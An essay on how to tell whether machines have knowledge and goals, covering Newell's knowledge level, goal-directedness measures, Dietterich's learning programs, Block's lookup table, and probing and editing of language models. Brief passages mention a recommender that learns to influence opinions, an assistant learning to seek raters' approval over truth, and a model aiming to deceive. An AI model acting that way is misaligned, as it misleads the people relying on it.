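The test of Kenton and colleagues can also reveal goals that a designer didn't intend. Consider a system that recommends articles and is trained to maximise clicks predicted by a model of its users. If the model was built from records of real users, a change in how articles affect people's opinions would change the predictions, and so what the system learns to recommend. By this test, the system is influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way, even though it is scored only on predicted clicks.

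They accept that the test excludes many things that people call agents. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Similarly, a robot might not adapt to anything after its training ends, but the training process would have produced a different robot in a different world. In these cases much of the goal-directedness comes from the system's history, as we would expect from Wright's account.

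The account depends on knowledge because the mouse will change its behaviour only if it is "aware" that the ice has changed. Kenton and colleagues put the mouse on the new ice many times and let its behaviour settle, so an experimenter doesn't have to say what the mouse believes. But if the mouse keeps going right, it may not want cheese, or it may be unable to learn about ice. Their proof that the procedure finds the correct agents and goals also assumes that every agent maximises its expected utility after each change, so the procedure does not define goals independently of rationality either.

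In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt argue that an agent able to adapt well to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. Part of their method is to mix two changes in different proportions and find the point at which the agent's best choice switches, which reveals how strongly one thing affects another. If they are right, any system that passes a demanding enough version of the adaptation test has knowledge of causes. The definition of a goal still wouldn't be circular, but we would rarely find sophisticated goals without knowledge.

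### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, returned to Dennett's idea that a goal is worth ascribing if it helps predict what a system does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), has a value for each combination of a policy and a goal. For a single choice between n options, it is

MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(d | s)] − ln(1/n).

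Here π_β(d | s) is the probability that an imaginary agent with the goal and competence β chooses d in situation s. This probability is proportional to the exponential of β times the expected utility of d. When β is 0, the imaginary agent chooses at random, and as β grows, it chooses the best option more reliably. The first term of the formula measures how well the best-fitting imaginary agent predicts the real one, and the second subtracts the score of a random guess. For a series of decisions, we add the results.

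Suppose a mouse can see whether cheese is to its left or its right, and both are equally likely. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best imaginary agent does the same, and the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

| What the mouse does | MEG for the goal of getting cheese |
|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time | 0.19 |
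| Goes left or right at random | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 |
| Always goes left | 0 |

Because β can be negative, a mouse that always avoids cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, and they note that one could give its score a minus sign. The measure does not distinguish a mouse that dislikes cheese from one that wants cheese but consistently acts against getting it, which is the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann described.

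The last row shows where the measure assumes knowledge. A mouse might go left every time because it wants cheese and is convinced that cheese is always on the left. It would still score 0, because the imaginary agents use the true consequences of each move in each situation. MEG therefore measures how well the goal predicts behaviour, assuming the system is correctly informed. To give this mouse credit for wanting cheese, we would first have to find out what it believes, then calculate expected utilities from those beliefs.

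If the goal is unknown, one can search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. The class must exclude functions that assign utility to the actions themselves, the kind of utility table Newell rejected, because any deterministic policy would then get a perfect score. In a test on a grid with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the rewarded area from one square to three. The score for the official goal fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because success is weaker evidence of a goal when it is easier to achieve. But the best score found by searching other goals stayed above 30, because the policy always headed for the nearest rewarded squares, and a narrower goal predicted that better than the official one.

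The scores also depend on where we observe the system. In the building with green doors, "reach the charger" and "reach the green door" predict the robot's choices equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experimental changes like those of Kenton and colleagues could separate true goals from ones that only happen to fit, but they left this to future work. Their measure has the practical advantage of being graded, and researchers have since tried to estimate it for language models.

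### Consistency, accuracy and limited computation

Some standards of rationality also seem independent of knowledge and goals. A robot that prefers room A to B, B to C and C to A has inconsistent preferences, whatever it believes about the rooms. This standard assumes that the robot has preferences, but not that it has any particular goal. It also rules out less than it seems to, because an observer can interpret almost any pattern of preferences as consistent by describing the options more finely, for instance by counting C as a different option when the alternative is A.

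Credences can be inconsistent too. If a robot has a credence of 0.8 that the charger is behind A and 0.4 that it isn't, the two add up to 1.2, but the laws of probability require them to add up to 1. This inconsistency doesn't depend on what the robot wants. But a robot looking straight at the charger behind A could have a credence of 0.01 that it is there and 0.99 that it isn't, and still be consistent.

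Accuracy is a different standard, which compares credences with the facts. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between a credence and the proposition's truth value, which is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. If the charger is behind A, a credence of 0.8 that it is there has an error of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and a credence of 0.5 has an error of 0.25. We can calculate both errors without knowing the robot's goals.

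Squaring the difference matters because someone whose credence is 0.8 expects the smallest squared error from reporting 0.8. Without squaring, they would expect a smaller error from reporting 1 (0.20) than from reporting 0.8 (0.32).

The philosopher James Joyce used scores like these in 1998 to argue for consistency. The robot with credences of 0.8 and 0.4 has a total squared error of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 if the charger is behind A, and 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 if it isn't. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would give lower errors in both cases, 0.18 and 0.98. Joyce proved that for any inconsistent set of credences, some consistent set has a lower error whatever the facts are, and that no alternative to a consistent set has a lower error in every case.

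The argument therefore derives a requirement of rationality from accuracy alone, with truth as the only goal. It still defines rationality in terms of belief, since there must be credences to score. And accuracy isn't the same as rationality, because a robot that guesses with complete confidence and happens to be right has no error. To judge a careful robot more rational, we have to ask which credences its evidence supports.

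Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian took nearly the opposite approach in "Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" (1995). They asked what a machine with limited speed and memory should do, and applied the standard of rationality to its program instead of its individual decisions. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would have a higher expected score in the given class of environments:

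best program = the l that maximises V(l, M, E, U),

where M is the machine, E the environments and U the measure of success. Suppose the door robot has ten seconds of battery left. A planner that always finds the best route but needs thirty seconds is useless. A quick search that succeeds 85 per cent of the time is better than a rule of trying the nearest door that succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and if nothing else that fits on the machine does better, the quick search is bounded optimal.

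This definition doesn't require the program to have beliefs, and it doesn't count the program as irrational for failing to work out every consequence of its information. It may be the best candidate for a definition of rationality that leaves out the agent's knowledge. It still depends on goals, because U is part of the formula. Somebody also has to specify E. If the robot will work in thousands of buildings, E can be a matter of fact about them. If it will work in a single building that nobody has seen, E has to express what the designer thinks the building may be like, so the definition depends on the designer's beliefs, though not the robot's.

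### Do norms of coherence apply to language models?

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish a thin sense of "rational", in which a system is rational if it does what it is supposed to do, from a richer one that evaluates the internal states behind its behaviour. Bounded optimality is close to the thin sense. For the richer sense, they separate being irrational, like a person with contradictory beliefs, from being *arational*, like a toaster, to which the norms of rationality don't apply.

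They argue that whether norms of coherence apply to a language model depends on whether it has beliefs. A model could contain information without believing anything, just as tracks in the snow carry information about wildlife though snow has no beliefs. It could also represent the world without having beliefs, because on their view a representation is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. For example, someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant represents something false but makes no mistake, whereas believing it would be a mistake.

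A model that has only learned to predict text seems to fail this condition. Its internal states serve their purpose if they help assign the right probabilities to the next token, and a false picture of the world would serve that purpose better if it predicted the text better. The training text also contains contradictions, so requiring the model to be coherent would conflict with what it is meant to learn. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such models are arational. But developers usually train a model further, and if they reward truthful answers, truth can become part of the purpose of its states. Connecting the model to a camera, or choosing true text for its training, might have the same effect. The model can then have beliefs, and the norms apply to it as they do to us.

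They also suggest how to measure a model's credence in p. Ask it whether p is the case, add up the probabilities of all the answers that assent and all those that dissent, and divide:

credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent).

If assenting answers have a total probability of 0.6, dissenting ones 0.2, and evasions the remaining 0.2, the credence in p is 0.75. If asking about not-p gave a credence of 0.35, the two would add up to 1.10, and by Joyce's argument some other pair of credences would be more accurate whether or not p is true. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't work for a model that can lie.

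Their argument grounds belief in training history, so the problem of the green doors applies to it too. As Hofweber and colleagues note, people who rate a model's answers reward what *they* think is true, and the model may learn to aim at approval instead. Their case against purely predictive models also seems to rule out human beliefs. Evolution favoured our ancestors' mental states for helping them survive and reproduce, and truth mattered only insofar as it helped. If human beliefs can still have truth as their standard, it is hard to see why a predictive model's picture of the world couldn't.

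They are more doubtful about norms for changing one's mind. These norms require a notion of evidence, which they couldn't find for the language models of 2024. A model that searches the web or runs a program before it answers seems to have something that serves as evidence, so their doubt is less convincing for such systems.

Even where the norms apply, a contradiction is hard to interpret. A model that first learned to predict inconsistent text and was then trained to be truthful is subject to two standards. If it asserts both p and not-p, it may be incoherent, or it may be accurately reproducing its training text. To distinguish these cases, Hofweber and colleagues propose training a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose consistency the experimenters control.

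## What tests would justify describing a machine at the knowledge level?

Newell held that a true level is a specialisation, meaning that only some of the systems at the level below can also be described at it. Engineers can draw a computer as processors, memories and switches with quantities of data passing between them, and Newell listed this "configuration level" beside the others. But he judged it closer to a pure abstraction than to a true level, because it lacks a full set of laws of behaviour and fits systems at two different levels.

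Knowledge-level descriptions would be uninformative if they fitted every system equally well, and this is a real risk. *Knowledge Level Modeling of Agents, Organizations and Technologies* argues that Newell's model presupposes only that a system persists over time and that the observer assumes it actively causes its own persistence. Firms can meet those conditions as easily as robots can.

The hypothesis would also be in trouble if predictions from knowledge and goals did no better than guesses for every system tested. Newell expected some predictions to fail, because errors at lower levels spread upwards and cause behaviour that the higher level can't explain, as when a loose wire makes a correct program print nonsense. Individual failures therefore don't refute the hypothesis, but they should be exceptions, with identifiable causes at the symbol level. Newell also held that engineers can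 use routine methods to build a system that meets a specification at a true level. If people could specify a robot's knowledge and goals but had to invent a new method each time to build one that met the specification, the knowledge level would lack this property, which the program level has.

### When does the principle of rationality predict a program?

Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* proposed a test for particular programs. A system is predictable at the knowledge level if an observer can predict its behaviour using the principle of rationality. The observer must predict future behaviour, because knowledge ascribed after the fact can be made to fit any behaviour. An observer who works backwards from a system's actions never needs to ascribe contradictory knowledge or conflicting goals, because the system has resolved any internal conflict by the time it acts.

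Dietterich's example is an agent called Garfield, who opens a refrigerator and eats the lasagna, meat loaf and milk inside. An observer might conclude that Garfield is hungry and knows that refrigerators contain food. But Garfield might instead want to be as heavy as possible, or believe that the refrigerator will explode unless he empties it. The observer sensibly rejects these explanations as implausible, but in doing so uses their own knowledge to help decide what Garfield knows.

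To find the limits of what a program knows, Dietterich imagined giving it unlimited time and memory before each action, and ascribed knowledge to it based on what it would then do. In practice, someone has to read the program and work out whether more computing would change its choices. A program learns at the knowledge level if the description of what it knows changes over time. Dietterich used the two properties to sort learning programs into three classes.

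| Class | Predictable from knowledge and goals? | Gains knowledge? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol-level learning | Yes | No | The safe-to-stack program |
| Determined knowledge-level learning | Yes | Yes | Prolog |
| Non-determined knowledge-level learning | No | Yes | ID3 |

The safe-to-stack program decides whether one object can safely go on top of another. It starts with a theory from which it can prove the answer for any two objects, though slowly. Suppose its teacher shows it a safe stack in which the upper object has volume 3 and density 2, and the lower one has volume 5 and density 4. The program proves that the stack is safe, then generalises the proof into a faster rule that x can go on y if volume times density is smaller for x than for y (here, 6 against 20). The program is now much faster, but with unlimited time it would have given the same answers before the lesson,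 so at the knowledge level it has learned nothing.

The programming language Prolog can serve as a database that does simple reasoning. Suppose a user enters the rule that all men are mortal and the fact that Socrates is a man. When asked whether Socrates is mortal, Prolog answers "yes". When asked about Homer, it answers "no", which Dietterich interprets as "don't know". After the user adds that Homer is a man, the answer for Homer becomes "yes". Prolog could not have produced that answer earlier, however long it ran, so it has gained knowledge. An observer who knows what the user typed can predict every answer.

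ID3, a program by Ross Quinlan, learns to classify objects from examples. In Dietterich's example, the classes are "pretty" and "ugly", and each object is red or black, small or large, and a circle or a square. After seeing a small red square that is pretty, ID3 classifies everything as pretty. After then seeing a large black square that is ugly, it switches to the rule that red things are pretty and black things are ugly. An observer who had credited ID3 with the knowledge that everything is pretty must now add the knowledge that the black square is ugly. These contradict each other, so the principle of rationality yields no definite prediction. To predict what ID3 will do, the observer must look at the symbol level, where ID3 stores its rule as a decision tree and is biased toward the smallest tree that fits the examples.

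Size would have separated the two examples just as well as colour, so ID3's choice of colour was arbitrary. ID3 will now classify a large red circle as pretty, though nothing in the examples supports that answer over "ugly".

Dietterich concluded that the knowledge level fails to describe and predict an important kind of intelligent behaviour. The failure is limited to predicting the step from examples to rule. Until the next example arrives, an observer can predict all of ID3's answers by saying that it knows red things are pretty and black things are ugly. But Dietterich's test is a poor guide to which systems respond well to evidence, because a program that has to revise what it holds is likely to fail, while Prolog passes only as long as nobody can tell it anything that contradicts what it already holds.

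One remedy that Dietterich considered is a theory of plausible reasoning, probably based on probability, that would determine how beliefs should change with new information. Another is to ask in which environments a learning method works. He noted that the knowledge level defines a system's knowledge without reference to its environment, and that consequently "the knowledge can be completely inaccurate". Leslie Valiant's theory of "probably approximately correct" learning instead compares what a program learns with the truth. Suppose only eight rules are possible in ID3's world: everything is pretty, everything is ugly, or one of the three features decides, in either direction. By a standard result, if one of the eight is true, 51 random examples give at least a 95 per cent chance that any rule fitting all of them is wrong about no more than 10 per cent of new objects drawn in the same way.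 The calculation is

(ln 8 + ln 20) / 0.1 ≈ 50.8,

where 8 is the number of rules, 20 is one divided by the permitted 5 per cent chance of failure, and 0.1 is the permitted error.

The classification also depends on where the observer draws a system's boundary. LEX, a program that solves integrals, starts with the operations it needs and learns which ones to try first. As a whole, it only gets faster. But if we treat its store of advice on what to try as a separate system, that system starts empty and later holds advice, so it gains knowledge. Dietterich also showed that a system can't gain knowledge in his sense without input from outside. A chess program that starts with the rules and improves only by playing against itself therefore learns nothing at the knowledge level, even though anyone choosing an opponent would want a description that includes its improvement.

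### Objections from people who build systems

Schreiber, Akkermans and Wielinga (1991), in *On Problems with the Knowledge Level Perspective*, examined four complaints about Newell's hypothesis:

- It can't represent control, meaning the order in which a system takes its steps. Two doctors may know the same diseases and symptoms, but the better one checks the likely causes first.
- It may be computationally inadequate, because a description can credit a machine with knowledge that the machine could never use in time.
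- It predicts little.
- It doesn't tell anyone how to build the system described.

Jon Sticklen had proposed an extension to overcome these problems. He thought Newell's account was good for analysing problem-solvers after the fact, but barely explained how to make predictions without looking at the implementation. His extension applies to agents that we can divide into smaller agents working together, so that observers can base their predictions on how the smaller agents cooperate.

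Schreiber and colleagues rejected all four complaints, partly on general grounds and partly from their work with KADS, a method for designing expert systems. They also argued that Sticklen's extension was unnecessary and partly undesirable. A KADS model describes the facts of a subject, the kinds of inference that use them, and the tasks that put those inferences in order. An expert's knowledge can then include control, such as testing the battery before taking the engine apart. Assigning facts to particular inferences also limits computation, because a program diagnosing a fault needn't check everything it has stored. Builders can start their design from these divisions and keep them in the finished program.

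These features also let a KADS model predict things that Newell's principle alone cannot, such as which question a diagnostic program will ask next. But these predictions depend on structure that Newell left out of the knowledge level. Like his problem spaces, a model with ordered tasks and inferences seems to fall between the knowledge level and the symbol level. The success of KADS supports describing programs by what they know more strongly than it supports a separate level at which an agent has almost no structure.

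### Is knowledge as real as anything else in science?

In *Representation and Rationality*, Kirsh (1983) wanted to show that knowledge states can be real, not just useful to ascribe. He was answering critics who held that ascribing knowledge depends on a manual for interpreting behaviour, that different observers can use different manuals, and that no standard could settle which manual is right. Kirsh replied that knowledge states are "potentially as robust as any in science", and he took robustness as the test of whether something is real.

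Philosophers of science usually call a thing robust if independent ways of detecting it agree. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin compared estimates of the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance, based on phenomena as different as the jiggling of tiny particles in water and the blue of the sky. The estimates agreed well, which would have been an extraordinary coincidence if there were no molecules. We could look for similar agreement about the door robot. One person reads its map, another watches where it goes when its battery is low, and a third asks it for directions to the charger. If all three conclude that it thinks the charger is behind A, a critic can't easily attribute that conclusion to one observer's manual.

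Kirsh didn't require a system to store a sentence for everything it knows. He thought the same knowledge could serve several parts of a system in different ways, and that it was "idle to hope for neat correlations" between knowledge and functional parts. He also followed Noam Chomsky in separating knowledge from the behaviour it produces. For example, someone who knows English grammar will still make mistakes when tired. The distinction is plausible, but it complicates testing, because a system's failure to act on knowledge no longer proves that the knowledge is missing.

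Kirsh had doubts about how far the approach could go. If a task and its surroundings are rigid, we can often work out what any system must know to perform it. He thought vision and muscular coordination were promising for this reason. Deliberation, however, is open-ended. Someone deciding whether to take a new job may need to consider a parent's health, the price of houses or a rumour about the manager, and nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. In the same year, Jerry Fodor was similarly pessimistic about explaining how people settle on their general beliefs.

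Anyone testing a machine should state the range of situations in which the knowledge-level description is meant to hold. A robot's success in a corridor with two doors may justify describing what it knows about chargers, but not what it knows about anything else.

### Five tests

The arguments so far suggest five tests for describing a particular machine by what it knows.

| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
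| Prediction | Knowledge and goals ascribed beforehand predict new behaviour better than the best rival account without beliefs | A rule such as "open whichever door worked last time" does as well |
| New goals | The robot uses what it already knows to pursue a goal it has just received | It has to learn where the charger is again for each new task |
| Revision | It changes its choices when the evidence changes, and gives more weight to better evidence | It goes on opening A after its camera has shown the charger moving to B |
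| Agreement | Observers who use different methods, and don't confer, ascribe the same states | One observer says that it wants a charge and another that it wants warmth |
| Editing | An internal change alters one ascribed state and its consequences, and leaves the other states alone | Correcting the charger's location also changes what the robot wants |

How much the prediction test, which resembles Dennett's criterion for a real pattern, can show depends on the rival explanation. If the charger stays behind A for weeks, the rule that the robot repeats what worked last time predicts its behavior perfectly. The two explanations give different predictions only when something unusual happens, such as when somebody carries the charger to B in front of the camera, so testers should look for such cases.

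To pass the revision test, a robot that has had the chance to learn how reliable its sensors are should take that reliability into account instead of reacting to every new signal. Suppose it has a credence of 0.8 that the charger is behind A. As we saw, it should switch to B when a sensor that is right nine times out of ten indicates B. If the sensor is right only six times out of ten, the robot should stay with A, because the weights are 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for A and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for B, which gives A a credence of about 0.73.

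Two observers can often agree about what a robot wants without having any evidence. If each says "it wants to charge" on a random 90 per cent of evenings, without looking at the robot, we should expect them to agree about 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Observers may also agree because they share assumptions about what robots want, which behaviour alone can't confirm. Their agreement is better evidence if one of them has only a record of the robot's movements and the other has only the contents of its memory.

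The editing test guards against misleading labels. Dietterich warned programmers who inspect data structures against assuming that a name in a program has its ordinary meaning, which Drew McDermott had called the "pretend it's English" problem. A line called "charger location" might affect only the colour of a lamp on the robot. If changing the line to "B" makes the robot recharge at B and send visitors there, while its other choices stay the same, we have a much better reason to call the line a belief about the charger.

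### Ten beliefs and ten goals

The new-goals test is easiest to understand as a crossed design, in which an experimenter tries every body of knowledge with every goal. In an invented example, a robot drives along a straight corridor. On each trial, the experimenter shows it one of ten coloured signs, from which it works out where it is, and tells it to go to one of ten objects. The experimenter records how many metres it drives, counting movement to the right as positive. A list of what the robot does needs 10 × 10 = 100 entries, one for each combination of sign and object.

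At the knowledge level, we need only ten beliefs about where the robot is, one for each sign, and ten goals, each of which is a place it wants to reach. These 20 ascriptions predict all 100 combinations by a single rule:

distance driven = place it wants to reach − place where it thinks it is.

Two of the signs and two of the objects are enough to show how this works.

| | Told to go to the charger (at 9 metres) | Told to go to the mop (at 1 metre) |
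|---|---|---|
| Sees the red sign (thinks it is at 2 metres) | +7 | −1 |
| Sees the blue sign (thinks it is at 6 metres) | +3 | −5 |

We could predict the −5 from the other three distances without knowing any of the positions. When the charger is the goal, changing the sign from red to blue lowers the distance by 4, so it should also lower the distance by 4 when the mop is the goal. In the full design, the 19 trials in one row and one column are enough to predict the other 81 distances, and the description could fail on any of them. A robot that chose its distances at random from the whole numbers from −9 to 9 would match each prediction at most about 5 per cent of the time.

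The description is shorter only because each ascription is a single number. If each body of knowledge were a map that listed the locations of ten objects separately, the ten maps would contain 100 locations, and the description would be no shorter. It is shorter because one belief about position affects what the robot does for all ten goals.

A robot can pass this test with false beliefs. Suppose somebody has moved the red sign from 2 metres to 5. When the robot sees it and goes for the mop, it will still drive one metre to the left, as we predicted, and stop three metres short. The test also doesn't single out one set of beliefs and goals. A robot that always thought it was one metre further along, and wanted to reach places one metre further along, would drive the same distances. Even a pocket calculator that subtracts one number from another could produce the whole table. To call one of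 the two numbers a belief about position, we also need the revision test, which checks whether that number responds to evidence about position.

### Which tests a lucky guess would pass

We can see which tests bear on epistemic content by applying them to the robot whose start-up routine filled in its map at random and happened to put the charger in the right place. An observer may well predict the robot's behavior best by crediting it with a belief about the charger. The robot can use the same map entry for new goals, such as guiding a visitor to the charger. Observers can agree about what it believes, and an engineer can edit the entry without disturbing anything else. These results make the description useful, and the agreement is also some evidence that the belief is more than an observer's interpretation. But they give no evidence that the robot has any reason for its belief.

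The revision test would justify describing a robot at the knowledge level, because when its charger is moved behind a new door, only a robot that relies on something like its camera will follow it there. Someone must still look behind the door to check whether the robot is right, because even a robot that responds perfectly to its evidence will be wrong if the evidence is misleading.

An engineer can also disconnect the robot's camera, move the charger, and see whether the robot's belief about the charger's location still updates. If it doesn't, the camera was keeping the belief up to date. This is close to Dretske's requirement for knowledge, that information cause or sustain the belief. Changing the belief directly shows only how the robot uses it.

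### Could a lookup table pass?

An observer can run most of these tests without opening the machine. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to show that behaviour alone can't make something intelligent. In his thought experiment, programmers write down every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one of the two participants always replies sensibly, and the machine stores them all. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine converses as sensibly as a person, but Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster, and that the only intelligence involved was the programmers'.

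A similar table could control the corridor robot by listing the right distance for each of the 100 combinations. If the table had an entry for every history of what the robot had seen, the robot would also change course after seeing an object move. The robot would pass the tests of prediction, new goals and revision, and people who only watched it would agree about its beliefs. By Newell's definition, the robot has whatever knowledge those observers can successfully ascribe to it.

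An engineer could detect the table by editing what the robot stores. If the robot stores the red sign's position as one number, changing that number from 2 to 3 will reduce all ten distances by one metre, whereas the table requires changes to ten entries. If the engineer changed only the table's entry for the charger, the robot would act as though the red sign were at 3 metres when its goal is the charger and at 2 metres when it has any other goal.

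A common objection to Block's lookup-table machine is that it couldn't exist. If a robot can see any of ten things at each step, there are 10⁸⁰ possible histories after 80 steps, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block replied that his machine only needs to be possible in principle, since he was discussing what intelligence is. This is a good reply to someone who wants to define intelligence or knowledge by behaviour, but it matters less to someone deciding how to describe a real machine. If a robot with a few gigabytes of memory passes thousands of tests that its builders couldn't have foreseen, it can't be using a complete table, so it must be working out its answers from something more compact. Behaviour combined with a limit on memory is therefore fairly good evidence of internal structure.

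Passing such tests is weaker evidence about what the machine's internal structure is. A robot could pass by combining a small table for common cases with a few rules of thumb, none of which corresponds to anything an observer would call a belief. Testers can make this less likely by choosing combinations far from those the builders or the training covered, and they can use editing to investigate further.

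A failed edit is not conclusive either, because a machine might store one belief in many places, so that changing one copy would have little effect or cause confusion. An engineer who found all the copies could write the same new value in each, and the machine would work out the consequences. With Block's table, the engineer would have to work out a new answer for every entry, and so would be doing the reasoning that we had credited to the machine.

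## Do today's language models pass those tests?

Training shapes whatever beliefs and goals a language model has. Nobody writes them into a map file and a target file, so researchers have to look for them after training. A result about one kind of system may not hold for another. A *base model* has learned only to continue text. A *trained assistant* has had further training, usually to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. An assistant becomes an *agent with tools* when someone lets it act, for example by running programs or moving objects, and shows it the results.

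### Do models encode more facts than they state?

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small, separate program that takes some of these numbers and estimates something about the text, such as how likely it is to be true. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Suppose a model had only two activations, usually near (2, 1) for true sentences and (0, 1) for false ones. A probe could ignore the second number and classify a sentence as true whenever the first was above 1. Real models have thousands of activations, so researchers find the weights by training the probe, without changing the model, on many sentences they have already labelled true or false.

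*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used a probe to test whether models encode more facts than they state. It covered three fairly small assistants (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct) and about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. The models had to answer from memory, without tools. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, added the right answer if it was missing, and used another language model to mark each answer right or wrong.

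They then paired every right answer with every wrong one and measured knowledge as a fraction:

knowledge of a fact = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs.

The scores can come from the probe or from the model's output. An output score is the probability that the model generates an answer, or that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. Pairing each of the two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. Gemma was most likely to generate "BMW", and its probability of generating the right answer was higher than that of the wrong one in only three pairs. Its probability of replying "True" was higher for the right answer in five pairs, and the probe's score was higher in all eight.

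Across the three models, the probe found more knowledge than any score based on output, by 40 per cent on average. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama. For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9 per cent of the questions, the model never produced the right answer, yet the probe scored it above every wrong one.

Whether Gemma knows who makes the bus therefore depends on how we measure knowledge. To predict its answer, we should say it believes that BMW makes the bus, and under Newell's definition that belief counts as knowledge. The probe shows only that somebody could work out the right answer from Gemma's activations. Similarly, the robot with the reversed sensor had correct information in its memory cell that its planner misused.

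A probe may also respond to something that merely tends to accompany right answers. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing answers to the same question and by training the probe mostly on facts the model could already state. When they used the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose from about 21 to 24 per cent. But the researchers had to apply the probe themselves, and without it the model still gave the less accurate answers.

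### When is an internal state a belief?

The methods of Ramsey and Savage are hard to apply to a language model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that we can offer a model a dollar if some proposition is true, but we can't pay it, and it might not care about money if we could. They propose looking instead for an internal state that marks statements as true or false. To count as a belief, the state has to meet four conditions, each a matter of degree.

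| Condition | What it requires | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects where we would expect the model to be right | On the usual test sentences, being true coincides with other properties, such as being widely believed |
| Coherence | Beliefs fit together and survive rephrasing, negation and combination with "and" | Some probes fail on sentences containing "not" |
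| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works for every subject | The activations that mark truth can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities |
| Use | The model draws on the state, as a belief, in deciding what to output | Nobody has a full account of how the model decides |

A later study retested probes that had been trained on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but not on negated ones like "Penguins cannot fly". When the test included negated sentences, the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. Guessing would have scored about 50 per cent, so the probes had probably learned something other than truth.

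A researcher can test whether a model uses an internal state by altering that state and observing how the model responds. In an example imagined by Herrmann and Levinstein, someone tells a model that it is raining and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The researcher shifts the model's activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards representing it as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state as a belief.

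Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable instead of accurate, and allowed that this might be more attractive philosophically. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains a model's success. Meeting their four conditions is therefore not enough for knowledge, because a state could meet them all without resting on evidence. A model that had acquired many true beliefs by luck, like the robot with the random map, would pass. They also set no requirement for how beliefs should change over time, partly because researchers had made little progress in measuring such changes. Meeting their conditions therefore doesn't show whether a state would pass the revision test.

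The condition of use depends partly on goals. As they observe, more true beliefs will help both a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive, but the two will produce very different text. We can check whether editing a belief changes what a model does without knowing the model's goal, but we have to assume a goal to predict how its behavior should change.

### Reading goals from the inside

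*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2025), proposed a programme that would cover goals as well as beliefs. Its central challenge, *thought logging*, is to build a system that lists an AI system's beliefs, goals and credences over time, given the facts about the AI's workings and, where they matter, its surroundings. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the resulting goal of moving the queen there, and the move itself. A complete log could be endless, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so Chalmers suggests logging only the states that are active or especially significant.

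He argues that researchers need to know more than which concepts are active in a system. If they detected "kill" and "humans", they couldn't tell whether the system was representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Identifying the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a system that believes there has been an earthquake is very different from one that aims to cause one. In 2024, researchers broke down the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, a trained assistant, into millions of features and found one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the assistant talked obsessively about the bridge. This is good evidence that the assistant had a concept of the bridge, but it doesn't show what the assistant believed about the bridge or wanted to do there.

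Chalmers distinguishes the information a state carries from how the system uses it. Probes can detect the information, but researchers have to intervene on the state to learn how it is used. He describes a 2023 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello. Their probes could tell from the network's activations which squares held black or white pieces. When they altered the activations so that a black piece on one square became white, the network made moves that suited the altered board. The network passed the editing test fairly clearly, though it did nothing but play Othello.

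Edits to general language models have been less successful. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J, a base model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit had some of the right consequences, such as advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But Chalmers notes that the edited model didn't supply "the Eiffel Tower" when given a sentence about Rome having a tower, with the name left blank. An edit that changed a belief about where the tower is should have worked in both directions.

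Probes don't obviously extend to goals either. To train a probe for beliefs, researchers label sentences as true or false by checking them against the world. They can't label a model's goals this way, because facts outside the model don't establish what its goals are. They would first need an independent way of knowing those goals. In this practical sense, knowledge is easier to isolate than goals.

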